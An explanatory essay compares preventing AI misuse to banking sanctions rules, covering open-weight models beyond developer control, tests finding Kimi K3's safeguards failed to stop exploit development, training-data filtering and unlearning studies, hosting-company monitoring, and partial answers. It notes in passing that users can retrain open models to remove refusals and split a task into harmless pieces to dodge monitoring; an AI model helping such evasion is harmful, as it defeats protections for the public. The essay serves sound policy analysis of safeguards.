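US law forbids banks to deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions list, however small the payment. The list works because the bank only has to establish who the customer is. An AI company can similarly refuse a short list of tasks to everyone, but it has to recognize those tasks even when someone describes them in harmless terms.

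### Models outside the perimeter

Launderers can avoid banks for a while by carrying cash across a border or using a less regulated money transmitter. But they eventually want to spend the money, and buying an apartment or a company usually brings it back to a regulated business.

Once a developer publishes the files that make up an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model privately, without having to return to the developer. The developer can't see the requests, ban the user or recall the model.

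Refusals trained into an open-weight model offer limited protection. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software flaws. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so the developer's best chance to prevent misuse comes before release.

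Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. As Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. It tried to preserve general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

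| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, presumably because finding a flaw and repairing one require many of the same skills. The cuts may also have come too late to affect what K3 had already learned, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training.

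Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open models from extending the limits of AI hacking ability. The table also shows that one company can achieve little alone, since an attacker could download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model instead.

Removing knowledge may work better when the subject is narrower and the developer starts earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the data for the first stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and was about as effective as safeguards added after training at keeping the targeted knowledge out of the models.

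In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. They filtered it out of the training data and also repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone. But that model had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion.

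A developer can also delay publishing a model's files. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai decided to test GLM-5.3 for safety before releasing its files because the model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Monitoring closed models is still useful as long as they are more capable. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. But Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only three months after K3, so that lead may not last long.

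Governments could also require companies that host AI models to monitor for misuse, much as they extended banking rules to money transmitters. Few people own computers that can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so many will pay a hosting company to run it. But a well-funded group could still buy its own computers, and the requirement wouldn't cover people who run smaller models on computers they already own.

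A strict perimeter would lose some benefits of openness. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

### Reading the request and answering part of it

An AI company can have its software read the request itself, while a bank has to work out what a payment was for. The company can also respond in more ways, because part of an answer may be harmless even when the full answer isn't, whereas sending only half of a suspicious transfer doesn't make that half safe.

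A home buyer and an arsonist might ask a model the same questions about electrical fires. The model can explain how to recognize dangerous wiring and when to call an electrician, without explaining how to make a fire look accidental. That answer gives the home buyer everything they need but helps the arsonist very little. Similarly, the model can tell a novelist who asks about a poison how the victim's illness makes the detective suspicious, without giving the dose.

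Partial answers make false alarms much less harmful. If leaving out a detail harms an innocent user a tenth as much as a complete refusal would, the company can reasonably do it on about a tenth of the evidence, provided that the missing detail is the one a dangerous user needed. The model should mark such an answer as incomplete, because it could otherwise mislead someone who relies on it.

This works badly when the useful and dangerous parts are the same, as with an exact description of a software flaw. A company then has to rely more on verified access.

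Reading requests also reduces users' privacy, and some companies are starting to give up the ability to do it. On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which the company can't read users' conversations with its AI. As Christakis points out, Meta can't easily refer such a conversation to the police or lose it in a data breach, but it also can't intervene to prevent harm. The model still processes each request, so in principle it could refuse or give a partial answer by itself. But Meta would lose human review and the monitoring across accounts that might reveal a task split into harmless pieces.
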